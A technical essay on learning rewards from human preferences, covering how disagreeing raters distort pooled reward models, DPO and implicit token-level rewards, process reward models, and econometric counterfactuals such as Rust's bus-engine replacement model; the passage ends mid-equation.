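In simulated five-turn chats, *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found that choosing the best reply at each turn could make the whole conversation worse, because replies that were acceptable individually led to harm in combination. One AI model played the user and scored each turn, while another scored the whole conversation. The per-turn scores evidently did not work as advantages, because maximizing advantages would have been good for the conversation too.

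*InterMT* (2025) collected human feedback on conversations that mix text and images. Training a judge on the first few turns helped it assess later ones, but the benefit shrank as conversations grew longer, partly because users' wishes changed. *TurnWise* (2026) concludes that skill in long conversations differs from what single-turn tests measure. It improved that skill in an open model by training the model on synthetic conversations, which avoids some of the work of having people read long transcripts.

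### Raters who disagree

Suppose half of all raters prefer answer A to answer B by a utility gap of 4, and the other half prefer B by a gap of 2. With a noise scale of 1, the first group chooses A 98.2% of the time and the second group chooses it 11.9% of the time. Together they choose A 55% of the time, so the reward model fits a gap of 0.20, even though the average gap is (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

The logistic curve flattens at the ends, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. As a result, the fitted gap can have the opposite sign from the average gap. If 40% of raters have a gap of +4 and 60% have a gap of −2, the average gap is +0.4, but A wins only 46% of comparisons and the fitted gap is −0.14. A chatbot trained on these comparisons would favour B, although A gives higher average utility.

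In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that pooled training serves a "mythical" user. They prove that if each real user makes only one comparison, no method can always find the answer with the highest average utility, however many users there are. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the noise scale is 0.1, every method has some population for which it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average utility. The standard method can do much worse when training must also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to serve.

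Economists usually deal with such differences by observing several choices from each person. In a latent-class model, each person belongs to an unobserved type, and the analyst estimates how common each type is and what its members prefer. The study of Iowa farmland similarly sorted fields by how strictly their crops alternated over the years.

The same approach works for the two groups of raters. If every rater judges A against B three times, the analyst can count how many raters choose A zero, one, two or three times. These four shares sum to one, so only three are independent. A two-group model also has three unknowns, the size of one group and A's win rate in each group. With unlimited data, the analyst could therefore recover two equal groups with win rates of 98.2% and 11.9%, and hence gaps of +4 and −2. With one judgement per rater, the analyst would see only A's overall win rate of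 55%.

Rankings also provide linked judgements. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of raters, and that raters must rank at least three answers. Repeated pairwise comparisons overcome this limit only if the analyst knows which judgements came from the same person.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask what is possible without assuming a fixed number of types. They want to rank language models by average utility when every user may have different preferences on every task. One of their estimators looks at how often a user chooses A in d repeated comparisons. If A wins w times, it estimates the gap as

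(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w))

with an empty sum counting as zero. The expected value of this estimate is the start of an infinite series for the true gap, so more repetitions bring it closer. In the example with two equal groups, it averages 0.43 with 10 repetitions per rater and 0.87 with 50, compared with the true average of 1. Large gaps need many repetitions because a rater with a gap of 4 hardly ever chooses B.

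Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, and that no method can improve on this rate. Existing data contain far too few repetitions. An early 2024 data set from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user, even counting votes on different questions.

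Repeating the same comparison also has a practical problem. These calculations assume that a rater's errors are independent each time, but a person who sees the same pair again may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. An analyst would then mistake that consistency for a very strong preference.

An average utility also requires a common unit. The gaps of +4 and −2 are in units of each rater's own noise. Suppose the first group's gap is really 1, with a noise scale of 0.25 instead of 1. Its choices would be the same, but the average gap would be (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 instead of +1. Repeating the comparisons can't distinguish these cases, so whether A or B is better on average depends on an assumption about how noisy different people are. *PEBS* (2026) describes a related problem with ratings from 0 to 100. People use the scale differently, and pooling the ratings mixes these differences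 with differences in quality.

Liu and colleagues argue that statisticians must first decide what to estimate, since an average utility, a separate utility for each group and a compromise between groups are different targets. Developers who pool the data have already chosen a target. Rawat compares pooling to a hidden voting rule and describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues. They showed that when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard fit can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

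### When the noise isn't logistic

Raters may share the same utilities but differ in how carefully they judge. Suppose everyone has a utility gap of 2 in favour of A, but half have a noise scale of 1 and half have a noise scale of 4. The first half choose A 88.1% of the time and the second half 62.2%, so the pooled figure is 75.2% and the fitted gap is 1.11. Pooling shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits one reward model to such raters, allows for their different reliability, and estimates how uncertain the scores are.

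If the same mixture of careful and careless raters judges every pair, their pooled choices follow a single curve, called a link function, that rises with the gap but isn't logistic. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to train a chatbot without knowing the curve's shape, using methods econometricians developed for choice models with unknown noise.

If the link is unknown and each prompt has only two answers, the data identify little more than the order of the gaps. Three answers per prompt provide more information because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B as often as B beats C, those two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. The rate at which A beats C then gives the link's value at twice the original gap. With enough variety in the comparisons, the data determine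 the whole link and all the gaps within prompts, except for their common scale.

The scale doesn't matter in Kallus's set-up because the developer fixes how far the chatbot may move from the original model, rather than the penalty weight β. Doubling every score then leads to the same chatbot, so Kallus can identify the best chatbot without determining f or the scale of the scores.

The link function must still be the same for every prompt. If raters are less certain about drug doses than about limericks, equal percentages no longer mean equal gaps. The method also can't resolve the earlier conflict between raters with gaps of +4 and −2, because there is no single gap between the answers for the link function to convert into a percentage.

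### Offering more than two answers

Asking people to choose from longer lists to get more information per question can produce a reward model that misranks answers. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this problem. IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the red-bus objection to the logit model targets. In the paper's experiment, one language model tended to give concise answers and another gave more informative ones. When each question offered one concise answer and three informative ones, the fitted reward model scored the concise answers higher, even though a large majority of the raters preferred informative ones.

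Suppose 70% of raters want an informative answer and 30% want a concise one. If they choose between one answer of each kind, the fitted score for the informative answer is higher by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the same raters, with the same preferences, choose among one concise answer and three informative answers of about equal quality, the 70% split their votes and each informative answer gets about 23.3%. The concise answer still gets 30%, so its fitted score is now higher than that of each informative answer by log(0.30/0.233) = 0.25.

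Xu and colleagues note that this flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which trains on pairs and then looks for high-scoring answers. But it complicates the advice to collect rankings of three or more answers. These longer rankings can reveal that raters belong to different groups only if the analyst uses a model that allows for those groups. With the standard logit model, the extra information would produce wrong scores.

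### Answers that raters never compared

All these results about unlimited data assume that raters compare the relevant answers. Kallus points out that this holds automatically if both answers in every comparison are random draws from the original chatbot, since a KL limit prevents the trained chatbot from giving any answer the original never gives. That is enough when data is unlimited, but relying on it can fail badly with real data.

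Suppose the original chatbot gives some odd kind of answer once in 10,000 times. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 answers, so raters will see this kind about twice. If the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else and β = 1, training multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and the trained chatbot will give it 69% of the time. At β = 2, that falls to 1.5%. A stronger penalty therefore protects against errors about rare answers, but it also limits how much the chatbot can improve where the scores are right.

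Liu and colleagues explain why accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal this problem. Those comparisons come from the original chatbot, but training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores, including answers that score highly by mistake. The result is usually repetitive or wordy replies that people dislike. One remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, or to subtract a penalty where the score is uncertain. Another is to collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots.

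Conversations add another gap in coverage if data collection always continues from the preferred reply, because raters never see what follows the reply they rejected. A deployed chatbot will sometimes give a bad reply and have to recover from it, but raters will have judged few conversations like that.

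## Direct preference optimization and credit for single tokens

The standard method trains a reward model first and then the chatbot. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model, because they can compute the scores from the trained chatbot's probabilities. A chatbot gives a probability to every token it writes, so researchers soon began using these probabilities as scores for single tokens and steps. But raters judged only whole responses, so their judgements alone can't determine how a response's score divides among its tokens.

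### Skipping the reward model

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best chatbot for a reward r has the form π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. It cancels when a rater compares two answers A and B to the same prompt, and the logit formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β · log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β · log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)))

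Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts π until this formula makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If the data are unlimited and cover every answer, and the network can represent any π, DPO produces the same chatbot as the standard method.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for those from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this task. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

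### One reward out of many

The quantity β · log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward. Rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of this form, provided the original chatbot gives every answer some probability. That reward is normalized so that the average of e^(r/β) over the original chatbot's answers is 1, which makes log Z(x) zero for every prompt.

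In the earlier example of two answers with scores of 2 and 1, training with β = 1 moved their probabilities from 50% each to 73% and 27%. Their implicit rewards are therefore log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62.

An analyst who uses the logarithm of Zurcher's choice frequencies as his reward makes almost the same normalization as DPO. Both subtract a soft value from the reward, but DPO also divides by π₀, because the original chatbot's habits aren't evidence of what raters like. Suppose the original chatbot gives the better of two answers 90% of the time and the trained one gives it 96% of the time. Then log π alone would put the better answer 3.2 above the worse one. Dividing by π₀ reduces the gap to 1, which is what the raters' choices imply. Also, Zurcher's choice probabilities were data, whereas DPO has to estimate the chatbot's probabilities from the raters' comparisons.

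The zero point of the implicit reward therefore has no meaning of its own, and a negative value doesn't mean that a response is bad. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the average implicit reward over the original chatbot's answers is zero before training and must be negative afterwards (−0.12 in the example with equal frequencies). This helps to explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training, which had puzzled developers. Developers commonly fine-tune the original chatbot on the preferred responses first, so those responses are typical of what it writes, and their average implicit reward has to fall.

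### Why whole responses don't fix token rewards

At the token level, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each new token is added to the end of the state. Suppose raters judge a response by the undiscounted sum of its token rewards, with logistic noise of known scale, and compare every pair of complete responses to one prompt. Their answers determine the token rewards exactly up to undiscounted potential shaping. This shaping adds h(s') − h(s) to each token's reward, where s and s' are the states before and after the token, and h is zero for every complete response.

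1. Shaping changes no comparison. Along any response, the added terms sum to h at the end minus h at the prompt. The first is zero and the second is the same for every response.
2. Conversely, suppose two sets of token rewards predict the same comparisons. Their totals must then differ by the same number c for every complete response.
3. Let d be the difference between the two rewards for a token, and let h be the sum of d over the tokens written so far. Responses form a tree, so there is only one way to reach a given partial response, and h has a single value there.
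4. Adding a token changes h by that token's d, so d = h(s') − h(s), which is shaping. Every complete response has h = c. Subtracting c from h everywhere makes it zero there and leaves all the differences unchanged.

Suppose a language has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The totals are 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 each for ba and bb. β is 1, and the original chatbot chooses a or b with equal probability at each position.

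A token's implicit reward is the change it makes to the logarithm of the average of e^(total), where the average is over the ways the original chatbot might finish the text. For a complete response, this logarithm is the response's total. It is 1.24 at the prompt, log((e² + e⁰)/2) = 1.43 after a first a, and 1 after a first b, so a first a gets 1.43 − 1.24 = 0.19.

| Token | Implicit reward | All credit on the last token |
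|---|---|---|
| a first | 0.19 | 0 |
| b first | −0.24 | 0 |
| a after a | 0.57 | 2 |
| b after a | −1.43 | 0 |
| a after b | 0 | 1 |
| b after b | 0 | 1 |

Every response's total is 1.24 lower in the first column than in the second, so both columns predict the same preferences for every pair. For example, both predict that raters prefer aa to ab 88% of the time and aa to ba 73% of the time. The four totals give only three differences to constrain the six token rewards, which leaves three numbers free, the values of h at the prompt, after a and after b. In a response of 200 tokens, h is free at the prompt and after each of the first 199 tokens.

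### The policy as a token-level advantage

*From r to Q* derives what the implicit reward of a token means. If V(s) is the soft value of a partial response, with the KL penalty included, then

β · log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

The right side is the soft advantage, measured relative to the original chatbot, and V is the log-average from the example. Since potential shaping doesn't change the advantage, the raters' comparisons determine token advantages once β and π₀ are given. In the example, starting with a has an advantage of 0.19. The comparisons can't show whether the raters like that opening for its own sake or care only about how the response ends.

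The advantage depends on how a particular chatbot is likely to finish the response, as well as on what the raters prefer. With β = 1, a scores 0.43 higher than b as the first token. If β is very large, the gap shrinks to 0, because the chatbot will finish the response at random and both openings have an average total of 1. If β is close to 0, the gap grows to 1, because the chatbot will surely follow an opening a with a second a.

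Changing the original chatbot can even reverse which first token scores higher. Suppose that when the first token is *a*, the chatbot writes *b* next 90% of the time, and everything else stays the same. Then *a* scores −0.28 as the first token and *b* scores 0.22, although the raters' preferences between responses haven't changed.

The evidence for useful token credit in *From r to Q* comes from a few examples. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards singled out these errors, while most other tokens kept similar scores. This is encouraging, but a model that had only learned to mark down surprising words could produce the same result.

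A second, less selective experiment varied the number of candidate texts kept during generation. In theory, searching for the most probable response under the trained policy is equivalent to searching for the best combination of reward and later value. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the responses very long and lowered the win rate again, as one would expect if the search were exploiting errors in the scores.

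### Contrastive preference learning

DPO starts from judges who add up rewards and ends with advantages. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume from the start that judges go by regret. For an agent with soft values and a noise scale of 1, the advantage of an action is log π(a|s), so the regret model becomes

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(sum of log π over clip 1 − sum of log π over clip 2)

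with each term discounted by γ for its position in the clip. A developer can fit π to the comparisons directly, as in DPO. The clips may start in different states and stop before the task ends, and outcomes may depend on chance.

This form removes the undetermined constant that made planners loop or stop early in the grid worlds. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so a constant can't be added to every log π. This constraint also explains why unlimited comparisons identify the policy. Without discounting, summing e^(score) over every possible last action of a clip eliminates that action, because its probabilities sum to one. Repeating this step leaves a single action whose probability the comparisons determine.

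Soft regret differs slightly from the regret Knox and colleagues tested on people. In the two-state bus example, ordinary regret predicts a tie between keeping a fresh engine and replacing a worn one. The soft advantages of these two actions are −0.05 and −0.65, so contrastive preference learning predicts that a judge prefers keeping the fresh engine 65% of the time. It scores the best action in a close decision lower than the best action in an easy one, and people may or may not judge that way.

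Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip is one action and both clips start in the same state. Adding up token rewards or token advantages gives the same preferences between complete responses to one prompt, because the two totals differ by the same amount for every response. The two assumptions would predict different preferences if raters compared unfinished text. In the token example, raters who go by advantage would prefer opening a to opening b 61% of the time, while raters who add up rewards would be indifferent if the last token earns all the reward.

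The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking objects from a bin. The researchers recorded 2,500 attempts per task by policies that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into 64-step clips, and labelled pairs of clips by regret, which they estimated from a fully trained policy. The main comparison method learned a reward under the assumption that judges add up the rewards in each clip, then ran reinforcement learning on the recorded data.

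Contrastive preference learning did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison and the robot received exact positions. With camera images, it did about as well as the rival method on most tasks, and it did better on four when there were many comparisons. It also trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the rival method, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

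These results show that the method is efficient, but they aren't evidence about how people judge, because the labels were generated to follow the regret model. This did not badly handicap the rival, since accurate advantages also work as rewards. Four other tests used 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. Contrastive preference learning beat the same rival on three of them but lost clearly on the fourth, scoring 48 points to the rival's 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the fourth data set doesn't follow the regret model, because one person labelled it using rules planned in advance.

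The method still requires a known γ. Also, with finite data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore give less weight to the rejected clip, which makes policies that stay close to the recorded actions score better.

### Implicit rewards as step-by-step scores

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, for example to show where a mathematical argument went wrong. Training one normally requires labels for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, instead train only on whether the final answer is correct. They define the score of a whole solution as β · log(π/π₀), fit it to these outcome labels, and then use the same log-ratio to score each step.

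They prove that the running total after each step is a soft average of the final score over the ways the original model might continue, as in the token example. This soft average lies between the plain average and the maximum, and β determines where. At β = 0.05, the value they used, starting with *a* in the token example would score 0.97 higher than starting with *b*, close to the limit of 1 for a writer who always finishes perfectly. In their tests, the method was better at choosing the best of several solutions to mathematics problems than a common alternative that labels steps by generating many continuations. Adding that alternative's step labels to the training did not improve the method further.

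Other researchers used these scores in training. According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), PRIME computes implicit rewards for every token and uses them to update the model as it learns. *AgentRM* (2025) and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) apply the idea to AI agents that act over many steps. The second paper justifies this by showing that the training objective is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model with step rewards. The equivalence holds for the sum of the step rewards, but many other sets of step rewards have the same sum.

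Random events create a problem for agents that doesn't arise in plain text. Suppose two runs of a shopping agent contain the same clicks, but the payment server fails after the last click in one of them. Raters will prefer the run that succeeded, but the log-ratios of the clicks are identical, so the model has to predict a tie.

Some recent papers treat the split of a response's reward among its tokens as a choice. *Se-DPO* (2026) notes that token rewards are not unique under potential shaping, adopts the log-ratio split as a convention, and justifies it by its results. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward differently among sentences and tokens but keeps the same total. The choice is mostly harmless when training optimizes the undiscounted reward of the whole response, because splits with the same totals then differ only by potential shaping.

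The split does matter when somebody uses the step scores separately. Yuan and colleagues rate a solution by its lowest-scoring step, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a training method, PURE, in which the worst step determines the value of a response. For the original chatbot, which usually follows a first a with b, the tokens of aa score −0.28 and 1.51, and those of ba score 0.22 and 0. The lowest-step rule ranks ba higher, although raters prefer aa 73% of the time.

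Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that training on whole solutions leaves the credit for steps "weakly identified". This is compatible with the result that comparisons determine token advantages, because that result requires comparisons of every response. Suppose raters compare only the two-token responses aa and ba. A policy that gives all the credit to the first token can fit their choices perfectly, and so can one that gives it all to the second. But one of these policies predicts that raters prefer ab to bb 73% of the time, and the other predicts 22%. A real data set covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so predictions about the rest depend on how the network generalizes.

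Gao and colleagues address this by training a model directly to score every partial solution by whether the attempt it came from ended in a correct answer. The score therefore reflects how often the current model succeeds from there. A step's score is the difference between consecutive partial scores, which makes it a kind of advantage. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also scores steps by such differences. The table compares the methods on two models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Choosing the best of several solutions depends on the score of each whole solution, while finding errors depends on how that score is split among the steps.

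| Method | Choosing solutions, 0.6B | Finding errors, 0.6B | Choosing solutions, 8B | Finding errors, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO log-ratios | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Log-ratios from outcome labels | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Scores for partial solutions | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

On the larger model, the three methods choose solutions equally well but differ at finding errors, as would be expected if they had learned similar total rewards but divided them differently within each solution. However, the error-finding test used solutions in an unfamiliar format, which may also have affected the results. Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings that log-ratio rewards can rely on superficial wording and transfer poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also studies this weakness.

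The step scores also affected training. When trained with only a check of the final answer, the smaller model averaged 14.5% on five sets of mathematics problems. Adding step scores from DPO lowered this to 14.0%, and adding scores for partial solutions raised it to 16.3%. Both kinds of step score helped the larger model, but the scores for partial solutions helped more.

So the log-ratio split gives the soft advantage for a given β and original model, which isn't always what a developer needs. A developer looking for the first mistake in a proof needs to know whether a step is correct. The soft advantage may not show this, because a correct step can lower the chance of success if it leads the model into a hard calculation, and a wrong step can do no damage if the model usually corrects it. Testing whether a split finds mistakes requires labels for the steps themselves.

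### When the chatbot can't represent the best policy

DPO's equivalence with the standard method also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption but still assume unlimited data.

Suppose the chatbot in the token example can't remember its first token when it writes the second. With an exact reward model, reinforcement learning finds the best policy with this limitation, which writes "a" as the first token 64% of the time and as the second token 78% of the time. DPO, fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs of responses, gives 50% and 71%.

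DPO and reinforcement learning compromise in different ways. Starting with *a* improves a response by 1 if the second token is *a* and worsens it by 1 if the second token is *b*. The original chatbot writes both endings equally often, so the two effects cancel in the comparisons that DPO fits. Reinforcement learning accounts for what the trained chatbot will write, which is usually a second *a*.

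A reward model that scores each position separately and adds up the scores can be too simple in the same way. The table gives the average total minus the KL penalty for each combination. The original chatbot scores 1.00.

| What is too simple | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| The chatbot | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| The reward model | 1.12 | 1.24 |
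| Both | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Shi and colleagues prove that the pattern in the first three rows is general. With unlimited data, the standard method is never worse than DPO if only the chatbot is too simple, and never better if only the reward model is too simple. If both are too simple, the methods tie when the two models are limited in matching ways, and otherwise either method can do better. Collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes doesn't always eliminate the difference in the second row.

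In that row, the log-ratios also no longer work as a reward that explains the raters' choices. The simple chatbot's implicit rewards predict that raters choose evenly between aa and ba, but raters prefer aa 73% of the time. Its token scores are therefore not the advantages of any reward that fits the data. New comparisons would reveal this error, unlike an error in how correct totals are split among tokens.

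Shi and colleagues think a chatbot is more likely to be too simple for its task than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while the chatbot's probabilities have to reflect, at every token, how the original model might continue and how raters would judge each ending. This may be why developers have been able to use small reward models, such as one with 6 billion parameters for a chatbot with 175 billion.

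Even when both networks are flexible enough, DPO may need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features of a response affect its reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to rely on only a few features can reduce its error to about √(k · log d / n). Ignoring constants, with 10 relevant features out of 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, these errors are 0.1 and 0.03. They are equal at about a million comparisons, so the result favours the standard method only below that number.

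## Using a learned reward when the environment changes

An analyst who only wants to predict what Harold Zurcher will do next month can use advantages as rewards without harm. But economists usually want rewards so they can predict what people will do after something changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data offer little guide to the effects of a lower tax. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut CO₂ emissions.

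A reward that fits past choices perfectly can still fail in a simulation of this kind.

### A workshop that stops restoring engines

Suppose the workshop in the two-state bus example starts fitting worn engines. A bus will now have high mileage next month whether the manager keeps the engine or replaces it. The manager knows this, and a replacement still costs 5.

Both actions now lead to the same state, so the value of the future cancels and the log-odds of keeping an engine are the difference in immediate rewards, r(s,keep) − r(s,replace). The table applies this formula to five sets of rewards from earlier sections, all of which fitted the manager's old choices perfectly.

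| Reward used | Predicted probability of keeping, low | Predicted probability of keeping, high | V(low) − V(high) before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.993 | 0.881 | 2.32 |
| Replacing set to 0 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 2.32 |
| Keeping set to 0 | 0.909 | 0.332 | −0.68 |
| Shaped reward, h(high) = −10 | 0.018 | 0.001 | −7.68 |
| log π as reward | 0.949 | 0.479 | 0 |

The real manager almost stops replacing engines, because a replacement still costs 5 but no longer brings any benefit. An analyst who used the shaped reward would expect him to replace nearly all of them. An analyst who used log π would expect no change, because log π is the soft advantage and already includes the benefit that a replacement used to bring.

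The last column explains the differences. Before the change, replacing an engine led to low mileage and keeping it led to high mileage. Removing the discounted values of those states from the old log-odds gives

new log-odds of keeping = old log-odds of keeping + γ · (V(low) − V(high))

The prediction depends on both terms on the right, but the manager's old choices determine only the first.

Even a little outside knowledge narrows the prediction. If the analyst knows only that a fresh engine is worth at least as much as a worn one, the second term can't be negative, so the manager will keep at least 94.9% of fresh engines and 47.9% of worn ones. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study bounds like these in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, because choice data determine only a narrow set of predictions exactly.

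The same problem affects rewards learned from judges who go by regret. From their judgements of the old workshop, replacing a worn engine has an advantage of 0 and keeping it has −0.37. A planner that uses these advantages as rewards will still replace worn engines after the change, and lose 2 every month compared with keeping them.

In the printer example, raters who judged by regret would score the clarifying question 3.29 above the guess. Suppose a developer then uses these scores in a service that sends one text message and can't receive an answer. The guess still earns a reward of 4 and the question now earns 0, but the learned scores still rank the question higher. Someone who knew the immediate rewards could work out the right reply for the new service.

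### Which predictions survive a change

For some changes to the environment, every reward that fits the old choices gives the same prediction, so an analyst can make that prediction without knowing which reward is the true one. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which predictions have this property in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*.

A subsidy of a known amount is the standard safe case. Two rewards that fit the same choices differ by potential shaping, and adding the same subsidy to both doesn't change that difference. Since the transition rule is also unchanged, the difference is still potential shaping, and both rewards still predict the same behaviour.

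A learned reward can give wrong predictions when a cost changes by a percentage. In the original example with a working workshop, the manager kept 48% of worn engines. The table shows the predicted share he keeps after a subsidy of 1 per engine or a 20% cut in the replacement cost.

| Reward used | Subsidy of 1 | Cost falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 32% | 32% |
| Replacing set to 0 | 32% | 48% |
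| Keeping set to 0 | 32% | 50% |
| Shaped reward, h(high) = −10 | 32% | 63% |
| log π as reward | 32% | 45% |

An engine costs 5, so the two columns describe the same event. In the second column, the analyst has to take 20% of an estimated cost, which depends on the normalization. Setting the reward for replacing to 0 was harmless when the workshop changed, but here it means that a 20% cut changes nothing. If the reward for keeping is set to 0 instead, replacing a worn engine appears to earn 0.7. Reducing that by 20% makes replacement less attractive, so the prediction goes in the wrong direction.

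Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that this affects one of Rust's own exercises, in which he varied the cost of replacement to trace out a demand curve for engines. If the cost can differ with mileage and is changed by a percentage, choices alone don't determine the curve. Rust could determine it because he assumed that the cost is the same at every mileage. Even predicting the effect of a subsidy in dollars requires some such assumption, because Rust used his estimate of the replacement cost to convert between dollars and units of the noise scale.

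An agent's old choices determine its behaviour after a reward change, whatever the transition rule, only if the change adds known amounts to the rewards, multiplies every reward by one common factor, or shifts every reward by one common amount. For known additions, the old choices also determine how much better or worse off the agent will be. They never determine this for a percentage change that alters the rewards, even in the special cases where they determine the new behaviour.

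Changes to the transition rule are rarely safe. The condition that Kalouptsidi and colleagues give implies that if at least one action keeps its old effects, the prediction is safe only if all the others do too. Keeping an engine has the same effects as it did before the workshop changed, so any change to the effects of replacing one would have made the prediction unsafe.

Many economic models are an exception. They split the state into a part that agents control, such as whether a firm is already in a market, and a part that they don't, such as demand. They assume that profits depend on demand through a formula with a few unknown coefficients. If that formula is right and demand varies enough in the data, firms' choices determine the coefficients, and the analyst can predict how firms would respond to more volatile demand.

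Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested how much this matters with data on American farmland. An earlier model of whether owners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero, for lack of better information. They added the resale prices of farmland, which they treated as a measure of V(s), the quantity that choices don't reveal, and rejected the zeros based on those prices. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in different directions to an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax might cause. Second-hand prices of fresh and worn buses could likewise provide a measure of V(s) for the bus company, if buyers value a bus as the company does.

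### Taking an option away

Removing an action is also safe if the remaining actions keep their rewards and effects. Van der Laan and colleagues show that an analyst can use log π as the reward to predict how the same agent will behave with fewer options, and how much better or worse the new behaviour is than the old. They suggest using this method when a platform removes an option or when a menu of medical treatments is restricted.

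For example, suppose a serial has two episodes left. At each episode, 30% of readers pay, 60% wait for free access and 10% quit. Paying and waiting both lead to the next episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The platform then ends free access.

1. At the last episode, the odds of paying against quitting are still 3 to 1, so 75% of readers pay.
2. With log π as the reward, the last episode used to have a value of log(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1) = 0. Without free access, its value is log(0.3 + 0.1) = −0.92.
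3. At the earlier episode, this loss multiplies the odds of paying by e^(0.9 × (−0.92)), or about 0.44. The odds fall from 3 to about 1.3, so 57% of readers pay.

Dividing up the waiting readers in proportion would have predicted 75% at both episodes. Fewer people pay for the earlier episode because paying also buys the chance to read the last one, and that chance is now worth less. The calculation used the discount factor γ but no information about how much readers enjoy either episode. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that comparisons between policies are generally no longer safe if the analyst evaluates them with a different discount factor or transition rule.

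Removing an option can also remove states. For instance, if a firm can no longer enter a market, the state of having entered last year may disappear. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then need a further condition on the transitions between the remaining states. Common models of entry satisfy this condition.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The shaped reward failed in the workshop example partly because the analyst recorded only one number for each action. The number for replacing a worn engine, +5, was accurate only while replacement led to low mileage. Potential shaping is sure to preserve the best policies in a new environment only if the bonus depends on the state that actually follows. Replacement would then earn +5 if it led to low mileage and −4 if it led to high mileage, and the predictions after the change would be correct.

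Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't solve the problem, because the old data contain no replacement that led to high mileage. The analyst therefore can't use the data to choose between −4 and any other reward for such a replacement.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the trouble can arise even if every outcome after the change was already possible before it. Suppose replacement used to restore the engine 90% of the time and now restores it 80% of the time. The true reward is −5 either way. Let x be the learned reward when the engine is restored and y the learned reward when it isn't. The old data require only that the average be right:

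0.9x + 0.1y = −5

Now pick any number for the average reward after the change, say +5:

0.8x + 0.2y = 5

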